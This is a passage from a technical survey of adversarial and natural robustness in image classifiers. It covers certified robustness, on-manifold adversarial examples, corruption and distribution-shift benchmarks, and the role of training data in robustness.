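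The close agreement between the two ceilings is striking, but it may be partly a coincidence:

- Three people from one research team are a small sample.
- They also misclassified some of the original photographs, which accounts for perhaps a third of their errors.
- The attack targeted the network, so their accuracy is not a worst case for human vision.
- The invalid images depend on the network under attack, so another network would produce different ones.

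The study does show convincingly that some perturbations within 8/255 change what people see.

Later results have raised the record but have not tested the ceiling. Wu and colleagues reported 74.97 per cent, only 1.26 points higher, after much longer training. The scaling law was fitted to WideResNets, so its constants might differ for transformers. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* derives scaling laws for the same problem and calls the best results "still far from satisfactory".

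### From attack scores to guarantees

All the scores so far are upper bounds, and stronger attacks sometimes lower them. One RobustBench entry scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an attack adapted to its defence reduced its score to 73.10 per cent. Another entry fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when evaluators tried adversarial examples made for a related network.

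A certificate is a proven lower bound on the distance to the boundary. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate at least as large as the perturbation budget. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. For one small network on RobustBench these are 32.24 and 32.64 per cent, so its robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. Its accuracy on unperturbed images is only 44.73 per cent.

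Certificates are cheap for a network with a known Lipschitz constant, or steepest slope. If the constant is L in the ℓ₂ norm, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

(top score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

The √2 appears because the lead is the difference between two scores, and an attack can lower one while raising the other. Designers often limit every layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1, which guarantees that L is at most 1 for the whole network. A lead of 0.5 then certifies a radius of 0.35, and computing it takes a single run of the network.

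Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose that class A wins with probability at least p_A, and that every other class has probability at most p_B. The proof asks how much a shift of length r could change these probabilities in the worst case:

1. After the shift, noisy copies become more likely in the direction of the shift and less likely in the opposite direction. The ratio between the new and old probabilities depends only on the position along that direction.
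2. The probability of A therefore falls most if the classifier outputs A on everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, and another class on everything beyond it.
3. That boundary is at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the input. The shift brings the input closer by r, so the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).
4. By the same argument, the probability of another class rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ).
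5. Class A stays ahead as long as the first value is larger than the second, which gives

r < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.326, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or 1.16. When p_B = 1 − p_A, the formula becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Ford and colleagues used the same expression to relate an ordinary network's errors in noise to the distance to its nearest boundary, but there it was only an approximation, whereas the smoothed classifier's prediction is guaranteed not to change within this radius.

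The guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence, because p_A has to be estimated from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, we can be 99.9 per cent confident that p_A is at least 0.9931, which certifies a radius of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies do, the radius is 1.91, an increase of only about half for a hundred times the computation.

Noise also makes images harder to classify. A diffusion model can remove most of it before classification. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a single function. Carlini and colleagues combined existing models in this way in 2022 and reported a certified accuracy of 71 per cent on ImageNet for an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5.

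That figure is close to the 71.0 per cent that Wang and colleagues obtained under attack, but the perturbation budgets are very different. Changing every value of an ImageNet picture by 4/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ₂ length 6.1, about 12 times the certified radius. Guarantees still cover much smaller perturbations than those used in attack-based tests.

### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

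Robust networks are usually less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with standard networks. When matched with standard networks of the same or a similar architecture, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet for the usual ℓ∞ budgets. The average gap was 3.5 points for the less demanding ℓ₂ budget on CIFAR-10. Only two robust networks were more accurate than their matched standard network, each by about 0.4 points.

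Some loss of accuracy is provably unavoidable on certain data. An example by Tsipras and colleagues from 2018 has one strong feature that agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time, and many weak features that together are almost always right. An adversary can shift all the weak features until they point to the wrong class, but cannot do the same to the strong one.

On ordinary inputs, the strong feature and the weak features disagree 10 per cent of the time, and the weak features are right. Under attack, they disagree 90 per cent of the time, and the strong feature is right. These disagreements look the same in both cases, so the classifier has to treat them the same way. Even with more data, a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on ordinary inputs can follow the strong feature in at most a tenth of disagreements, which limits its robust accuracy to 9 per cent. If it always follows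 the strong feature, its ordinary and robust accuracy are both 90 per cent.

Photographs may not resemble this example. CIFAR-10 training images are far enough apart that a classifier could be both accurate and robust on them at the usual ℓ₂ budget, and ordinary and robust accuracy have risen together. Wu and colleagues' network classifies 95.76 per cent of ordinary images correctly, compared with 94.78 per cent for the standard network on RobustBench. Adding generated images improved both its ordinary and its robust accuracy, so a shortage of data must have caused much of the loss of accuracy in earlier networks.

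Despite this result, robustness may still reduce accuracy on clean images. The transformer was trained on 50 million extra images and had a different architecture, and the best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. The matched comparisons have a similar weakness, because they may compare a robust network trained on generated images with a standard network that wasn't. A fairer test would be to train one architecture on the same generated images with and without attacks.

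The answer probably also depends on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, some perturbed photographs of deer look like horses, and a robust network must still classify them as deer. Perfect robustness at that budget therefore conflicts with human judgement on some images. It doesn't have to reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, as long as no real horse looks like one of the perturbed deer.

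## Are networks robust to changes that keep an input realistic?

Adversarial training mostly protects a network against patterns of specks that no camera would produce. Networks could be much more robust to changes that keep the picture believable, or just as fragile. Stutz, Hein and Schiele tested this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* by searching for errors along the data manifold.

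### Searching for errors along the manifold

An experimenter needs a description of a manifold to move along it. Stutz and colleagues first built a synthetic dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The letter, the typeface and six numbers for the transformation determine each image, so gradient descent can search over those six numbers directly.

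For real images they had to learn the manifold. They used handwritten characters (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces labelled male or female (CelebA). For each class they trained a separate generative model, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder turns the code back into an image. They then searched for the change to the code that most increased the classifier's loss:

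maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) over all ζ with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3

Here z is the image's code, ζ is the change to it, dec is the decoder, f is the classifier and y is the correct label. Each decoder has learned only one class, so the new image should still belong to it.

The search found errors on every dataset, but these errors were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes were meaningful ones, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

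The study also measured how far ordinary adversarial examples are from the manifold. On FONTS, the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. A cruder approximation of the EMNIST manifold, based on each image's 50 nearest neighbours, gave the same result.

Ordinary attacks on FONTS pictures lead almost straight off the manifold, but a random perturbation would too. The pictures have 784 pixels, and for a given letter and typeface only six directions lead along the manifold. If the manifold were flat, a random perturbation would end at a distance from it equal to 99.6 per cent of the perturbation's length. The measurement therefore shows that ordinary attacks do not favour the manifold's directions, but not that they avoid them.

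### Is on-manifold robustness the same as generalisation?

Stutz and colleagues argue that robustness along the manifold is essentially generalisation. An image on the manifold is one that the data source could have produced, so a network that misclassifies it has made an ordinary generalisation error.

To test this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell. The relationship was clear for FONTS and EMNIST and weaker for Fashion-MNIST, where the generated pictures were less like real errors. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. More data therefore improved the boundary along the manifold without moving it much farther from the data in other directions, as the off-manifold explanations would predict.

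The two quantities still differ, because test error is an average over random images, whereas an attack searches for the worst image near each one. On the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, a search found nearby errors even though random testing had found none. Those spheres have nearly 500 intrinsic dimensions, and the manifolds in the later study have far fewer, so test error may be a better guide to the worst case on those manifolds. It is unclear whether the spheres or the manifolds are closer to ordinary photographs.

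If on-manifold errors are generalisation errors, training on them should improve accuracy. On FONTS it did, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST, where the learned manifold was less accurate. Training on the worst shifts, rotations and other simple transformations restored the benefit on both datasets, and worked better than applying the same transformations at random. Ordinary adversarial training on FONTS needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of standard training.

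### Better generators and human judges

When the manifold is learned, an apparent error may also arise because the change altered the picture's true class or because the decoder produced an unrealistic picture. For instance, most of the on-manifold faces in CelebA were not very realistic.

Approximating the manifold also affects which attacks look strongest. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* reports that approximate on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones, which seems to contradict Stutz and colleagues. But the comparison depends on how far each attack is allowed to search, and a limit on changes to a generator's code has no obvious equivalent in pixels. One of the paper's two methods replaces the manifold with the flat subspace in which the training images vary most, and a point in that subspace may not look like a photograph.

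Diffusion models make far more convincing pictures, but they are hard to steer towards a classifier's natural mistakes. The obvious method adds the classifier's gradient at each denoising step to push the picture towards a wrong label. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) point out that this can produce an ordinary adversarial example instead. They suggest that this happens because the decision boundary is close to realistic images. A faint perturbation is enough to give the picture the wrong label, so the diffusion model can keep the rest of it almost unchanged.

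Their method averages the classifier's scores over transformed copies of the picture, which weakens finely tuned perturbations. It also steers the picture towards a mixture of the true class and the wrong one, because many natural errors involve misleading context. For example, a network that associates sharks with the sea may misclassify a shark lying on sand. The resulting images fooled the attacked network about as often as those from the best existing methods, and fooled other networks much more often. As a set, they were also statistically closer to photographs that networks misclassify.

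However, a picture that mixes two classes may not have one correct label, and a statistical comparison between collections of images cannot show which label is right. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) reports that images from an earlier, related diffusion search gradually moved away from their original class, until people could easily notice the change. *ImageNet-D* (2024) instead uses text prompts to generate objects against varied backgrounds, and includes realistic pictures that CLIP misclassifies.

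The most direct way to check whether altered images still look realistic is to ask people. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) proposes two requirements for attacks that are not limited by a pixel norm. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, and they must not rate it as noticeably more modified than real images from the same source. The study collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 participants. All six attacks tested, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, failed to produce images that passed as unmodified.

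These ratings undermine the assumption that a picture from a diffusion model is automatically on the data manifold. They don't make the networks' answers correct, because a picture can look edited and still clearly show a cat.

### Corruptions and new photographs

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the most widely used set of common corruptions. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five levels of severity, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. CIFAR-10-C does the same for the CIFAR-10 test images.

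Even the file format affects the scores. Ford and colleagues found that networks did better on images corrupted in memory than on the published JPEG files, presumably because compression had damaged the published images further.

Other test sets contain real photographs and artworks:

- ImageNetV2 is an attempt to repeat the collection of the ImageNet test set.
- ObjectNet shows everyday objects in a variety of scenes, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's.
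- ImageNet-R contains about 30,000 paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 classes.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs, also from 200 classes, that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

ImageNet-A scores are unusual because of how its photographs were collected. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that networks less accurate on ordinary images than the ResNet-50 used to select its photographs did little better than chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Photographs that one network misclassifies can therefore be much easier for slightly better networks, and a low score on them does not show how well a network would classify typical new photographs.

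### Accuracy beyond the trend

A network that does well on a new test set may simply be a better classifier overall. To separate this from robustness, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as the accuracy on the new test set beyond what accuracy on the original one predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the new one, and β is the trend among 78 networks trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness. The trend is a straight line once both accuracies are converted to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 90 to 95 per cent is as large as one from 50 to 68 per cent.

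Suppose the trend predicts 68 per cent accuracy on the new test set for a network with 80 per cent on the original, and 79 per cent for a network with 90 per cent. If the first network scores 75 per cent on the new set, its effective robustness is 7 points. If the second scores 76 per cent, its effective robustness is −3 points, even though it is slightly more accurate than the first on the new images.

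A method could raise effective robustness while lowering the network's accuracy on both test sets. So the study also reports relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new test set when the method is added to a given network.

The study evaluated 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions. For ordinary networks, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (R² = 1.00, rounded). Hardly any method for improving robustness raised a network above this trend. The main exceptions were some networks trained on much more data, but their gains were small. One lost 7.5 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while the trend predicted a loss of 8.6.

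These losses are not an unavoidable result of harder pictures, since people are about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

### Scores of recent models

Newer networks do far better on some of these tests. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces an image encoder of the same name and compares it with other large encoders. The researchers left each encoder unchanged, trained a linear classifier on its outputs for ImageNet images, and tested that classifier on the other test sets. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while PE and SigLIP 2 learned from images with text.

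| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 81.7% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 84.6% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
| PE | 89.3% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 89.0% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 91.1% | 86.9% | 79.0% | 19.6 |

PE is almost as accurate on the photographs in ImageNet-A as on ordinary ImageNet images, so these photographs are no longer especially hard. But the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 is still 7.0 to 7.8 points, close to the 7.5 points of the 2020 network. The tests also rank the encoders differently. SigLIP 2 is well ahead of DINOv2 on renditions and ObjectNet, but behind it on corruptions.

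At this level of accuracy, wrong labels in the test sets matter too. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators checked 2,972 difficult ImageNet images against several suggested labels, without knowing where each label came from. They accepted the label from the language model GPT-4o for about half of the images, either alone or alongside an earlier label. Some apparent errors of strong models on hard photographs are therefore correct answers.

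Corruptions remain a problem for recent models:

- CLIP's average accuracy across the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions was only 25.7 per cent in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026). It ranged from 13.0 per cent with Gaussian noise to 55.0 per cent with changed brightness.
- *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested 23 open models on questions about videos. On driving videos, simulated snow lowered their accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points, rain by 8.9, fog by 8.7 and night by 6.4.
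- *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models that handle images, sound and text. Noise cost the six proprietary models an average of 11.6 points and the eight open ones 11.3, so the proprietary models had no clear advantage.

Human checks can both improve and distort these comparisons. The annotators for *Modality Fault Lines* removed test items that they could no longer interpret. For some corruptions this left mostly easier items, which probably explains why a few models appeared to improve on damaged inputs.

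Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because they depend heavily on how severe the change is. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise visibly reduces CLIP's performance from severity 3, but shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor, does so only from severity 4. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one model's advantage over another may disappear when the same change is made slightly stronger. It found this brittleness in large pretrained models too.

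### Does adversarial training help with natural changes?

If wide margins made networks robust in general, adversarially trained networks should also do better under noise, blur and fog. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared four ways of training the same architecture: ordinary training, training on images with added Gaussian noise, adversarial training, and training with AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that other researchers had selected for ordinary accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark tests robustness to those changes.

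The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities.

| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
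| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under noise and some kinds of blur, but reduced it under fog and changed contrast. Part of the reduction arose because adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Relative to each network's own accuracy on those images, changing the contrast lowered accuracy by about 10 points for the adversarially trained network and 14 for the ordinary one. Fog lowered it by about 15 points for the adversarially trained network and only 6 for the ordinary one.

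Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on how the results are averaged. It raised average accuracy from 77.3 to 81.0 per cent, but was 8 per cent worse on the benchmark's usual summary. That summary divides a network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error, then averages the ratios. Under changed brightness, for example, the adversarially trained network's error was 13 per cent and the ordinary network's was 5, and the resulting ratio of 2.6 outweighs a large improvement on noise.

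Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. Noise has much more of its energy at high frequencies than natural images do, while fog and contrast changes are concentrated at low ones. They added single wave patterns with a fixed L2 norm to test images and found that the ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far less sensitive at high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive at the lowest. This agrees with the earlier finding that adversarial training widens margins most at high frequencies. They also placed a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network. Like adversarial training, the filter improved accuracy on noise and blur but reduced it on fog and contrast.

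The account fails in one important case, fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency patterns, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent. They suggest that networks cannot easily learn to ignore low frequencies, which carry much of the content of natural images. Fog also washes out the whole picture in a structured way that the matched noise does not imitate.

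AutoAugment varies the training images without using worst-case perturbations. In this experiment, it had the best average performance under corruption, ahead of adversarial training, and it beat ordinary training on every corruption except pixelation.

### Adversarial training and unaltered images

The evidence from real photographs is also mixed. The study by Taori and colleagues included networks that used extra data or a robustness method. Among these, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks and 0.24 with effective robustness to common corruptions. Neither kind of robustness is much use for predicting which network will do best on newly collected photographs.

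Wider margins seem more useful when the natural change is small. Taori and colleagues also tested networks on groups of neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to people, and counted a network as correct on a group only if it classified every frame correctly. On two such test sets, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness. Their predictions were more consistent from frame to frame than expected from their accuracy on single frames.

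Adversarially trained networks were still less accurate overall. Adding adversarial training to a ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points on the first test set and 0.7 on the second. Adversarially trained networks have since become much more accurate on CIFAR-10, so repeating the experiment with current ones might show a smaller loss or even a gain.

Renditions were the clearest success. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and was 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart without adversarial training. This makes sense if adversarial training reduces a network's reliance on fine texture, because a painting or sculpture of a dog keeps the dog's shape but not the texture of its fur.

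A later comparison of 55 ImageNet models, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture. Pretraining on more data, or pretraining without labels, significantly improved natural robustness, while adversarial training improved adversarial robustness, especially in transformers. The paper describes the trade-off as inherent, but comparing existing models can't rule out a training method that would avoid it.

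Results for multimodal models do not yet show whether adversarial training itself improves robustness to realistic changes. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that encoders from large-scale adversarial training handle common corruptions better than other robust encoders do. This supports scaling up adversarial training, but isolating the effect of the training itself would require a comparison with equally large encoders trained without attacks.

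### Which part of the training data matters?

More data does not reliably improve effective robustness. In the study by Taori and colleagues, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the trend on new photographs, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google was 0.23 points below it.

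The researchers then trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, and on subsets with 125, 250 or 500 classes. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy on both the original and the new test images, but the networks stayed on the same trend. Randomly sampling a dataset changes its size but not the kinds of pictures in it, so these results suggest that the source of the images matters more than their number. The experiment could not rule out an effect of size that appears only in datasets larger than ImageNet.

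CLIP gave researchers a better opportunity to test this because it had much higher effective robustness than earlier networks. It also differed from them in several ways at once, including its use of captions, its loss function and its huge set of web images.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), by Fang and colleagues, tested these differences separately. It concluded that the choice of training images matters most for CLIP's large gains in robustness, and that the size of the training set, the use of language and the loss function have little or no effect. Training on images from YFCC, a collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr, instead of ImageNet changed robustness substantially. Captions still help indirectly, because they make it easy to assemble a large and varied training set.

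*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. The cause is hard to isolate partly because replacing one training set with another changes many things besides diversity. A new training set may improve robustness because it contains more kinds of scene, or just because its pictures happen to resemble the test set.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that larger training sets helped much more on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C. The paper suggests that this is because web collections contain many drawings and paintings, but few pictures with the noise, blur and weather effects of ImageNet-C. If so, some of the apparent robustness to drawings and paintings comes from training on similar images, and a network that scores very well on ImageNet-R could still fail on a kind of image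 that was rare in its training data.

### What a pixel-space margin implies for realistic changes

An input margin covers realistic changes as well as adversarial ones, but realistic changes are usually much longer than the margin.

Suppose fog moves every value in a CIFAR-10 image a fifth of the way towards a light grey, and the values typically differ from that grey by 0.5. Each value then changes by about 0.1, so the whole change has an ℓ₂ length of about 5.5, or 11 times the usual budget. If neighbouring values typically differ by 0.05, shifting the image sideways by one pixel produces a change of length about 2.8. A network could therefore be perfectly robust at the usual budget and still have no guarantee against light fog or a one-pixel shift.

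Besides the margin, the direction of a change matters as much as its length. If the boundary is flat and a distance r away, a change must have length r/c to reach it, where c is the component of the change's direction along the shortest path to the boundary. The invented numbers below show how a network with a wider margin can perform worse in fog.

| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
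|---|---|---|
| Margin, r | 0.1 | 1 |
| Component of fog along the shortest path, c | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Distance to the boundary in the direction of fog, r/c | 10 | 4 |
| Label after fog of length 5.5 | Unchanged | Changed |

The second network's margin is ten times as wide, but its boundary is closer in the direction of fog because the network relies more on low frequencies. This may explain the losses that Yin and colleagues measured under fog, although they did not measure distances to the boundary in that direction.

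The margin around one photograph provides even less information about a newly collected one. Pictures of two different dogs are so far apart in pixel space that a guarantee around the first cannot cover the second. Whether the network recognises the second dog depends on which patterns it has learned. Adversarial training can change those patterns in ways that help, as with renditions, or hurt, as with fog.

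The margin is the right measure when an adversary can alter pixel values directly, which Taori and colleagues stress is a real security problem. But it can't replace testing the network on the kind of images it will receive when the camera, weather or location changes.
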